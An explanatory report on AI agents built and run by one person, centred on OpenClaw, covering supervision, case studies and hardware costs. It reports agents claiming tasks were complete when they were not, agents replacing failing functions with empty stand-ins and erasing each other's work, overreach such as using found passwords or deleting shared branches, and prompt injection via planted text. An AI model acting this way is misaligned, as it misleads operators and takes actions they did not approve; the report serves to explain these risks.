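# AI agents built and run by one person: feasibility, supervision and hazards

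## What a one-person AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps towards a goal. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. It can draft an e-mail, for example, but needs access to a mail account to send it. Other tools include web browsers and command lines. Companies sell finished agents, but a private person can also assemble one from free software, a model that somebody else trained, and their existing online accounts. The best-known kit for this is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread in early 2026.

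A solo-built system is an agent that one person assembled or configured and runs, even if someone else trained its model. The operator is the person who sets the agent up, grants its access and can switch it off. Some researchers write "owner" instead. In a company, different people usually build, test, approve and monitor a system. Here one person does all of these jobs or leaves some undone. This raises the questions of whether one person's money and hardware suffice, how effective that person's supervision is, and what harm follows when the agent fails or somebody misuses it.

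### An inbox, once round the loop

Suppose the operator messages the agent from a phone, asking it to tidy the inbox, archive the old newsletters and say which emails need an answer. The message goes to the harness, the software around the model that runs the whole process. The harness combines the message with standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions and a description of each available tool. It sends the resulting text, called the context, to the model.

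According to freeCodeCamp's tutorial *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the model outputs either a reply in plain words or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for a particular tool with given parameters. In this case it outputs a tool call to list the messages in the inbox. The model cannot reach the mailbox itself, so the harness checks that the request is well formed, fetches the list using the operator's login, adds it to the context and calls the model again. The next tool call may fetch the full text of thirty messages, and the one after that may archive twenty-two of them. When the model outputs a plain reply, the harness delivers it to the operator's phone and the run ends.

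The agent loop is a repeated cycle in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out and the result goes back to the model. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists its stages as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (passing output on as it appears) and persistence (saving the record).

The harness carries out every action, so it is also where permissions take effect. If it runs whatever the model requests, the model's output is in practice a command with the operator's full authority.

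The context contains both the operator's request and messages that the harness fetched, most of them written by strangers. Harnesses label the parts, but a model can still give a part too much or too little weight. Prompt injection is text in a web page, message or file that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction.

The model retains nothing between calls. An agent's memory is text that the harness saved earlier and puts back into the context. If the operator points out that the landlord's circulars are not newsletters, the agent can save this correction to a file, and the harness will include it in the context next time.

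### OpenClaw as a complete system

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a single program that runs continuously on the operator's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds the connections to all the messaging services (WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a chat page in the browser), so the operator can write to the agent as they would to any other contact. ClawDocs' *Core Concepts*, a community guide to the software, explains that the same program runs the agent loop, the tools and the scheduler. Phones and other computers can join as "nodes", which lets the agent use their cameras, screens and location.

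According to its security guidance, OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway. The guidance warns that if several people can message the same agent, each of them can steer everything it has permission to do.

What distinguishes one installation from another is mostly a folder of plain text files, the workspace. The developers give each file a purpose in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*:

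| File | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, priorities, rules for using memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and manner | Every session |
| USER.md | The operator's preferences, relationships and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Selected long-term facts and decisions | Private sessions only |
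| Dated files in memory/ | One log per day | Recent days at the start, older ones through search |
| skills/ | Add-ons, each with instructions and sometimes scripts | When the session loads its skills |

A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives an agent a new ability. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort the workspace by function into capability (the skills), identity (persona, rules and the profile of the operator) and knowledge (long-term memory). They note that identity and knowledge files are prose and affect events only through the model, while a skill may contain a script that runs on the computer without any model reading it first.

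The agent can write to these files as well as read them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of OpenClaw agents on a closed server, notes that the agent can even change the file with its own operating instructions. A change made in one conversation goes into the context of the next session, where it affects further actions and possibly further changes. According to ClawDocs, a nightly process also copies lasting facts from the daily notes into MEMORY.md by default, without any conversation. An operator therefore can't rely on an earlier reading of these files to know what they contain now. An agent's persistent state is the memory, settings and skills that it keeps between sessions and may change itself.

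The files also do not enforce anything. If an operator writes "never make purchases without approval" into SOUL.md, the model will usually comply, but ClawDocs rightly calls this an instruction rather than a control, because only the harness can block a purchase.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, OpenClaw can start the loop without waiting for a message. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used in February 2026, the gateway triggered a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes. The model received a checklist and either acted or returned a fixed code for "nothing to report", which the gateway suppressed. The developers have since retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation now receives an ordinary scheduled job named "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes by default, waits until the agent is idle and sends any news to the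 operator's private messages.

Other recurring work goes to the scheduler. OpenClaw's *Automations* explains that it stores jobs, wakes the agent at the set time and can send the result to a chat or another program, or leave it undelivered. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives inbox review as an example of such a job. An operator who wants a tidy inbox every morning at seven sets this up once, and the loop then runs daily with nobody present. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* specifies that the gateway keeps its jobs on disk so that a restart does not lose them.

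In early 2026, an agent built by one person still needed a fair amount of that person's time. Shapira and colleagues had expected their agents to write themselves to-do lists and work through them at each heartbeat, but the agents almost never did so without explicit instructions. Instead, they asked their operators for detailed directions, even when told to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, which may explain part of this, though the pattern persisted after an update. During set-up, people also had to install missing software by hand and help the agents open e-mail accounts, although one agent set up an e-mail service by itself over several hours of trial and error. The software has changed a good deal since, so these observations may not hold for later versions.

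An agent's settings determine what it can access, and the defaults are permissive. The agent works in a folder called the workspace by default, but its tools can reach other files on the machine unless the operator turns on a sandbox, an enclosed area with restricted access. According to ClawDocs, the sandbox is off by default. Permission prompts, which ask the operator to approve an action before it runs, are also optional. A bypass mode lets the agent act without them. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* nicknames this mode "YOLO", and it is the default for commands on the operator's own machine. OpenClaw defends this choice for a single trusted operator: "That default is intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself." The same guidance concedes that no "perfectly secure" setup exists.

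### Why people call it a cognitive system

When people call such an agent a "cognitive system", they mean a model together with memory, planning and action. In OpenClaw, text files supply the memory and tools supply the action. The model plans without a separate component, by writing steps into its context or a file and later working through them. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the files as a scaffold that gives a language model a lasting identity, memory and abilities.

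The idea is older than language models. In the early 1980s John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar, and John Anderson was developing the ACT models that led to ACT-R. Both are cognitive architectures, general designs for a mind with a small working memory, long-term stores and a cycle that selects the next step by matching rules against the contents of working memory. In 2023 Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths applied the scheme to language models in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. The context serves as working memory, and the model replaces most of the rules. OpenClaw's files fit this scheme fairly well, with daily logs for episodes, MEMORY.md for facts and skills for procedures. A researcher can no longer inspect which rule produced a step, as was possible in Soar, because a language model's choice leaves no comparable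 trace.

The word "cognitive" does not imply an inner life. Shapira and colleagues likewise note that they use verbs such as "believed" and "refused" as shorthand for observable behaviour.

### Training, running and assembling

"One person can now build an AI" may mean that one person can train a capable model, run one, or assemble an agent around one. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

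Training a model means producing its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, from a vast amount of text. For the models used in capable agents, this takes data centres and large teams. Adjusting an existing model's weights costs far less, but it relies on training that someone else has done.

A local model is one that a person runs alone, by keeping the finished weights on their own machine and computing every answer there. This is possible only if the model's developer has published the weights. Standard hardware, meaning a computer that a private person can buy in a shop, from a small board to a desktop with one or two graphics cards, may have too little memory for a large model or produce text too slowly to be useful.

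Assembling an agent requires neither of these. Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, with live connections to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the machine's own files. They tried it with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All four were hosted models, which run on the computers of a provider (the organisation that trains or serves the model), and customers pay for them by use. The Mac Mini only had to run the harness, so a description of a powerful agent on a cheap computer may leave out that the model runs elsewhere.

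Using a hosted model rather than a local one also affects oversight, because the provider stays involved. Shapira and colleagues describe how the provider influences an agent through training and system-level constraints, while the operator does so through instruction files, permissions and settings. The provider also receives the context, including any private notes the harness has put into it, and can close the account. An operator with a local model gains privacy but loses this outside check, which may be a weak one.

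### What supervision requires

Supervision is the operator's ability to notice what the agent does, understand it, and stop or undo it in time. It requires all three, and any one can fail on its own.

It is hard to notice what an agent does when its loop runs at night. OpenClaw saves a transcript, but someone has to open it. A scheduled check sends no message if it ends in "nothing to report", and the model's output determines whether it ends that way.

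An operator cannot understand the agent's actions if they cannot read the command on the screen, or if the agent's account of its work is false. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the computer contradicted the report. Checking the result directly, for example by looking at the mailbox, is therefore more reliable than reading the agent's summary.

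How quickly an operator must intervene depends on what the agent has done. The operator can move archived newsletters back days later, but can't recall an e-mail once the recipient has read it. Stopping the agent also takes some knowledge of the installation. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* uses "supervision" to mean that an operating system service automatically restarts the gateway, so an operator who kills the process may find it running again a moment later, with its scheduled jobs intact.

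Human supervision of an agent takes four forms, which differ mainly in when the operator does the work:

- The operator can set limits beforehand. In the inbox example this could mean an account with permission to archive but not to delete or send. Such a limit holds while the operator sleeps, though only against actions that the operator thought of.
- Operator and agent can plan jointly. The agent lists the messages it intends to archive, and the operator corrects the list before anything happens.
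- The operator can monitor the work live, either by watching the actions as they appear or by answering permission prompts. Many prompts bring on approval fatigue, a decline in attention that follows from answering them.
- The operator can review the work afterwards, from transcripts, daily logs or the history of the workspace files. This is the least disruptive form, and it comes too late for anything irreversible.

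An agent that recognised its own limits would reduce the operator's work. Shapira and colleagues use a scale by Reuth Mirsky that runs from L0, no autonomy, to L5, full autonomy. An L2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An L3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person; getting stuck and waiting does not count. Shapira and colleagues place their agents at L2 because they could send mail and run commands but did not reliably recognise when to defer to the operator. The operator of an L2 agent therefore has to notice when to step in.

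In an organisation, the operator would not be the last safeguard. Institutional safety review means that people other than the builder test and approve the system, before and during use. It normally adds testers with no stake in the system's success, a record of who accepted which risk, a place to report incidents, and somebody with the authority to stop a release over the builder's objections. A conscientious hobbyist can run some of the same tests but cannot provide independent review alone.

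### Four reasons for a dangerous action

It is often hard to tell from a harmful action alone why an agent took it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discusses its programming agent in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The article distinguishes four reasons why an agent might do something harmful.

An agent can overreach while pursuing the right goal by doing things the user would not approve, such as using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in the way. The engineers consider this hard to catch because each step looks like sensible problem-solving.

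In an honest mistake, by contrast, the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or somebody else's branch of a software project as its own. Some cases could count as either overreach or an honest mistake. In one case from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on the local machine.

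In prompt injection, an outside attacker plants text that diverts the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. The remaining possibility is that the model pursues a goal of its own, which researchers call misalignment. At the time of its Opus 4.6 model, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tested each model for it before release. This is a developer's statement about its own products, and newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6.

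Any of these causes could explain a missing e-mail. The agent may have deleted it to free storage space that the task required, or mistaken the only copy for a duplicate. A sentence hidden in a newsletter may have prompted the deletion, or the model may have been pursuing a goal that nobody had given it. Joint planning would probably have exposed the mistake about the duplicate, because the operator would have seen the message on the list of planned deletions. It offers little protection against a newsletter that the agent opens only after the operator has approved the plan. An account without permission to delete would have prevented the loss in all four cases, provided that the agent had no other way into the mailbox.

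## Working systems that one person has built

A single working example shows that one person can build an AI agent. It doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or how well the system would work if someone else ran it. It also matters whose model and computer the system used, and whether anyone besides the builder checked the result.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, an early example of an agent built by one person that reached a mass audience. The user typed in a goal, and the program ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in an agent loop, with tools for searching the web and writing files. In practice, it often repeated the same steps or lost track of its goal, and each pass through the loop cost money.

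The models and the software around them have changed since then, but the loop is much the same. GPT-4 needed long instructions to write commands that the program could read, whereas developers now train models to make tool calls. Auto-GPT worked when somebody started it at a command line, while OpenClaw runs all day and takes messages from a phone. Auto-GPT also asked its user to approve each step unless they switched on a "continuous mode", but OpenClaw starts in bypass mode, which skips these approvals.

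Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started OpenClaw as a hobby. Gizmodo dates the launch to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* puts it "barely a month" before mid-February 2026, which is probably closer to when most people first heard of it. Steinberger dropped the first name because Anthropic threatened legal action over its similarity to Claude. According to Ha (2026), in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, he then chose Moltbot, and later switched to OpenClaw because he liked it better. The software spread within weeks on the promise of an assistant that would manage calendars, book flights and join a social network for other AI assistants.

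Steinberger told Fortune (2026) that the agents had solved problems he had never programmed them for, such as transcribing voice messages. He also said he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. That was the cost of maintaining a popular project, and an operator with one installation gets the software for free. On 15 February 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him, but Steinberger wanted OpenAI's newest technology.

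In his announcement, quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he also set himself the aim of building an agent "that even my mum can use", and wrote that this would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". This implies that OpenClaw was then for people who understood what they were installing. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, made a similar point in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026). He credited the project with trying to keep its users alert, but doubted that most of them would understand the risks, and thought the average user might want to stay away. He saw an advantage in hobbyists trying such agents before companies did, since everyone would learn how they fail.

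The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reports a plan to move OpenClaw to a foundation and keep it open source, with OpenAI's support. Its developers have kept changing the software since then, and it is no longer one person's project. An installation can still count as solo-built, but the operator starts from defaults that others have set.

### A benchmark record by an independent researcher

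ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, verifies scores on 120 puzzles that it keeps unpublished. On 3 February 2026 it announced a score of 72.9% for a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher. This was the highest score on its list at the time, compared with 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro.

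Land trained no model of his own. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how he developed the system over several months in the autumn of 2025, with AI tools helping to write the code and compare designs. It works in two stages:

1. The system sends the puzzle up to 29 times to three hosted models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5). Some attempts receive the grids as text and others as a slightly distorted picture, while a third group has to write a program that performs the transformation. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.
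2. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each judge reads all the attempts together with their reasoning and picks two answers. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the guesses.

A simple majority vote would be cheaper but less reliable, because on hard puzzles the models tend to agree on the same wrong rule. In one case, twelve attempts produced one wrong grid, eight produced another, and only one attempt was right. The judges included the right grid in their guesses. Land estimates that the judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids in the published puzzles than a vote would have. For 17 grids, however, the judges passed over a correct answer that was among the attempts.

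Land also found that detailed instructions on how to reason worsened results on the hardest puzzles. He attributes this to models spending effort on following the template and to all the attempts then converging on similar answers.

The official run cost $38.99 per puzzle, or roughly $4,700 for the whole set. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, so Land paid about twenty times as much to score twenty percentage points higher. Some of that money probably went on failed requests. In his own run on the published puzzles, which cost about half as much per puzzle, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed and the system had to repeat them.

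ARC Prize ran the system on puzzles that Land had never seen, which is a better outside check than most solo projects can offer. But the result comes from a single run on one benchmark, and Land notes that repeated runs could give noticeably different scores. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

The verified run is also weaker evidence about agents than a run of Land's full system would be. The full system lets some attempts write a program, run it, look at the output and correct it, which is an agent loop. ARC Prize used an OpenAI privacy setting that disables tool calls, so those attempts had to write their programs in one go. The 72.9% therefore comes from a fixed sequence of model calls that one person designed.

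The lead was short-lived. On 27 February Imbue (2026), an AI company, reported 95% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a method that repeatedly alters programs and selects the better ones. This is Imbue's own figure and may not be directly comparable with a verified score. Land had written earlier that models released after his submission in December had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and that his contribution was the design rather than the score. Someone who builds a system on hosted models can outperform the models themselves for a while, but the next release may do as well without the added system.

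### Research experiments on one graphics card

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, an agent loop for machine-learning research. The agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and decides what to try next. The operator writes a text file of instructions and can leave the agent running overnight. In *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Tan puts the output at about 100 experiments a night on a single GPU, which is consistent with the five-minute limit.

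*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in Karpathy's own, longer trial, the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Karpathy then applied the same changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the software on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight.

The "one graphics card" on which Karpathy tested the published version was an Nvidia H100, a data-centre card that few individuals own, though many rent one by the hour. Kahn does not name the hardware used in the two-day trial. A single card could run at most 576 five-minute experiments in 48 hours, so the trial must have used more cards, shorter experiments or somewhat more time. The card also trains only the small model, while the agent that edits the code depends on a separate, much more capable model.

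Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods for tuning models automatically that large companies have used for years. He replied that older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The critics are right that the search for better settings is old, but Karpathy also has a point, because one person could not previously let a program that reads research papers choose the experiments.

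The loop can run unattended because Karpathy restricted it heavily. The analyst Janakiram MSV, whom Kahn cites, notes that the agent may change only one file, has one measurable target, and has a fixed time limit for each experiment. A bad idea therefore wastes five minutes and gets a poor score. An agent that tidies an inbox has no such score, and its mistakes may go unnoticed for weeks. Even with a score, an agent that makes hundreds of attempts will get some better scores by luck. The gain on the larger model suggests that at least part of Karpathy's result was real, although he and Lütke both reported their own figures.

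### The Bun port: one engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by himself in a year, in the programming language Zig. By 2026 it had grown to more than 535,000 lines and had recurring memory errors, many of which the language Rust catches before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days in May. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

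Sumner first spent three hours with Claude working out rules for translating typical pieces of Zig code, and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 workflows, each an automated loop for one kind of job, such as translating files, removing compiler errors or repairing failed tests. In a typical loop, one instance of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it without access to the first one's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances worked at once on a rented server.

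Two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a folder began to issue commands that could set aside or erase one another's unfinished work. Later, when Sumner asked for all parts of the program to compile, the agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that caused errors. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and looking for problems like these. When he found one, he changed the instructions for the loop instead of repairing the code by hand.

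No one could have read a million new lines in that time. Sumner read much of the new code alongside the original, but his main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in a third language and so works with either version. It has about 60,000 tests on Linux alone. He merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that he skipped or deleted none. Nineteen known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) still got through, and Bun's developers have since fixed them. Most came from lines that look identical in the two languages but behave differently.

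Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026) searched the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which indicates that the port is running on a very large number of computers, though it may still have faults.

This may not count as a solo project. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works there. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 that was not then publicly available. The port used about $165,000 of model input and output at list prices, or $15,000 a day. Claude Code provided the software for running the workflows, which Sumner says he would otherwise have had to write himself. The agents also had a complete working program to copy and a test suite that defined success. In the programme for an event in Tokyo, Anthropic attributes the work to "his team".

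The case shows that one engineer can supervise a very large amount of agent work over a short period if they know the program intimately, give the job their full attention and can test the result independently of the agents. A private person could copy the arrangement on a smaller scale, but they would have to pay for the model themselves, and most personal projects don't have 60,000 tests.

### A small team without a large model

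The systems described so far all depend on large models built by others. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in 2002, claims to be building a system without one. *The Secret is Out* describes his system, which learns concepts step by step from a curriculum, roughly as a child would, instead of from vast amounts of text. He says his team has brought it to the language and reasoning level of a three- or four-year-old with less than ten person-years of work and no spending on cloud training. The goal is an adult-level system that learns and runs on a single off-the-shelf computer.

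Voss has 12 people, about half of whom write lessons and tests for the system, and he wants about 50 more to reach the goal within 18 to 24 months. This makes it a small-team project, even if the finished system would fit on one desk. Voss also offers little evidence. He mentions the company's own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests but gives no scores and names no outside tester. Comparing a program with a child of a certain age is not very informative without the tasks that the program passed and failed. Until someone outside the company has tested the system, the claim can't count as an existence proof, as Land's verified score can.

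If the claim is accurate, it also shows how much work independence takes. After more than a year of focused work by a dozen people, most with eight years or more on the project, Voss's system is at the level of a small child, whereas an OpenClaw operator can simply pay for access to a far more capable model.

### Who supplied what

The table separates the builder's own contribution from what came from elsewhere.

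| System | The builder's part | From elsewhere | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The original harness | The models, many of the skills and later development | Outside researchers, after its release |
| Land's ARC-AGI-2 system | The mix of attempts and the judging | Three hosted models | ARC Prize, in one run on unpublished puzzles |
| autoresearch | The training code, instructions and score | The model behind the agent | An automatic score and users' own reports |
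| Bun port | The plan and the supervision | An employer's unreleased model and harness, existing code and tests | The test suite and use in released software |
| Voss's system | Design and lessons, by a team of 12 | No large language model | Voss's own account |

One person can clearly build a capable system in weeks or months. The people who have done so are hardly typical, though. Karpathy and Sumner are among the best-known programmers in their fields, and Land could afford to spend about $2,400 on a single test run. OpenClaw partly makes up for these advantages by letting others start from Steinberger's work, but researchers who set it up in early 2026 still ran into a good deal of trouble.

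Every successful builder relied on a large laboratory's model, which leaves them exposed to price changes, outages and the model's replacement. Land warns that it may be impossible to reproduce his exact result once the providers change their models.

The successes also come from tasks where a program can check the answer. Land's verified score was still below 75%, which is acceptable for puzzles but would be alarming in an agent that pays bills. The checks on his system, autoresearch and the Bun port measured whether the output was right, not what an agent with access to somebody's mail and money would do if a stranger tried to deceive it.

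## What a standard computer can run, and what it costs

Most of the builders described so far used hosted models, which charge on an ongoing basis but leave little of the work to the builder's own computer. An operator who wants to do without a provider needs a very different machine, and has to pay for that expensive hardware at the start.

### A small computer and a hosted model

When the model is hosted, the home machine runs only the harness, so a very small computer is enough. OpenClaw's *Raspberry Pi*, a guide to running the gateway on that single-board computer, lists a minimum of one processor core, 1 GB of memory and 500 MB of free disk space. It recommends at least 2 GB of memory and estimates about half an hour for installation.

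OpenClaw's guide puts the hardware at $35 to $80 with "no monthly fees", which is true of the board but leaves out the cost of the model. The hardware price may also be out of date, because Raspberry Pi, which makes the boards, mentions supply constraints and price fluctuations for the type of memory in its larger boards. The company suggests PicoClaw, a slimmed-down agent, for the Pi Zero 2 W, a board with only 512 MB of memory that OpenClaw's guide rules out.

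The same guide advises against local models on a Pi, because even small ones are too slow to be useful.

### Fitting a model into memory

The size of a local model depends on how many parameters (weights) it has and how many bits the machine uses to store each one:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB, more memory than any gaming graphics card has. Most operators therefore use a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely and loses some accuracy. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model needs 15 GB. Real files are slightly larger because they also contain scaling factors. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, assume 0.54 bytes per parameter in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible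 on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), which would make the file 16.2 GB.

The context takes up memory too. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, about four characters each in English. For every token in the context, the model keeps intermediate results so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the length of the context:

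cache memory in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The heads are the parallel units each layer uses to draw on earlier text, and the factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a "key" and a "value" for every token. A model with 64 layers and 8 heads of 128 numbers per layer, with each number stored in one byte, needs about 131,000 bytes per token, or 2.6 GB for a context of 20,000 tokens.

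Older designs need several times as much. Somala and Emberson assume about 7 GB for 8,000 tokens and 16 GB for 20,000. Allowing another 2 GB for the software, they calculate that, with the shorter context, a 24 GB card can hold a model of about 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB card can hold one of about 40 billion.

An agent needs more context than that, because its instructions, memory files and tool descriptions all take up context before any work begins. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends at least 32,000 tokens for OpenClaw, and 64,000 where memory allows. For cards with 24 GB, it suggests Qwen3.6 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters. On Epoch's assumptions, the cache for 32,000 tokens would take up 28 GB by itself, so the suggestion works only for models with a much smaller cache. With the 64-layer design above, the weights, cache and software would total about 21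 GB, which fits on the card.

### How fast a local model can answer

To produce one token, the processor has to read from memory all the weights that the token requires. That sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A machine that reads 400 GB a second can produce at most about 27 tokens a second with a 15 GB model that uses every weight for each token.

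Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model's layers into many blocks, the "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. If 3 billion of the 30 billion parameters are active, the machine reads 1.5 GB per token, and the ceiling rises to about 267 tokens a second. The model still needs 15 GB of memory, because the next token may need different experts.

Long contexts lower the maximum speed because the machine also has to read the cache for every new token. With 2.6 GB of cache, the first model drops from 27 to 23 tokens a second. The mixture-of-experts model would drop from 267 to 98 with a cache of the same size, reducing its speed advantage from about ten times to about four.

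The table applies the formula to four machines, using the manufacturers' bandwidth figures.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling, 30 billion active | Ceiling, 3 billion active | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 8 GB | 17 GB/s | Does not fit | Does not fit | Up to $80 in OpenClaw's guide |
| Mac Studio, M1 Max | 32 GB | 400 GB/s | 27 tokens/s | 267 tokens/s | $1,999 at launch in 2022 |
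| Nvidia RTX 4090 card | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 67 tokens/s | 672 tokens/s | $1,599 at launch in 2022 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 tokens/s | 1,195 tokens/s | Under $2,500 in August 2025, according to Epoch |

The prices for the two cards don't include the rest of the computer. All of the prices predate late 2026, and because memory is in short supply, a buyer may now pay considerably more.

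Real speeds are well below the ceiling. Ian Paterson runs OpenClaw on a Mac Studio like the one in the table, with Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model that takes up about 14 GB. The formula gives a ceiling of 29 tokens a second, but he measured 13.2. Computation, the cache and the rest of the software probably account for the difference. At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens takes 38 seconds, and a job needing ten such replies takes over six minutes. Paterson found this noticeably slow but reported two weeks of use without a failure.

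Those six minutes don't include reading the prompt, which depends on computing power instead of bandwidth. The model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it reads, so a 20,000-token prompt requires about 1.2 quadrillion operations from a model with 30 billion active parameters. The M1 Max performs around 10 trillion operations a second and would need about two minutes. An RTX 4090 is at least eight times as fast. The machine can cache the processed prompt, so the longest wait comes at the start of a session. Agents have a longer initial wait than chatbots because they start with much longer prompts.

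Guidance on how much hardware an operator needs varies widely. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended at least two fully upgraded Mac Studios, or graphics cards of similar capacity, costing $30,000 or more. It described a single card with 24 GB as adequate only for lighter prompts, and slow even then. NVIDIA, which sells the cards, suggests models for cards with as little as 6 GB. Both may be right, since a small model can sort newsletters but is likely to lose track in a job with dozens of steps. According to OpenClaw's current guidance, its set-up program now recommends a model for the machine and tests whether that model can make a real tool call before switching to it.

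### The hosted bill

Providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output). At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, its model for long programming and office tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, for more demanding work, cost twice as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, for simple high-volume jobs, cost $0.10 per million tokens for input and $0.50 for output.

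By default, OpenClaw checks in every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If each check-in sends 20,000 tokens of instructions, memory and recent conversation, the agent uses 960,000 input tokens a day on check-ins alone. With Opus 5.5, this costs $3.84 a day, or about $115 a month. Replies of 250 tokens would add 24 cents a day.

Tasks cost more per run because the harness resends the whole context at every step. A task that starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each step uses 290,000 prompt tokens over ten steps, although the last prompt contains only 38,000. With 500 tokens of output per step, the task costs $1.26.

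Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider keeps the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next prompt begins with the same text. Opus 5.5 users pay $5 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to read it back, a twentieth of the normal input price. In the ten-step job, the harness would store each piece of text once and read it back at every later step. Input then costs 24 cents instead of $1.16, and the whole job costs 34 cents.

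A five-minute cache would raise the cost of check-ins half an hour apart by a quarter, because the owner would pay to store the text each time and the cache would expire before the agent could read it back. A one-hour cache costs $8 per million tokens to fill, but each reading renews it. If 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens in each check-in stay the same and the agent runs around the clock, the input cost of a day's check-ins falls from $3.84 to about 70 cents.

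The next table combines these assumptions into a month of 30 days, with 48 check-ins and five ten-step jobs a day.

| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | Month without caching | Month with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $623 | $146 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $311 | $79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $156 | $40 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $8 | $2 |

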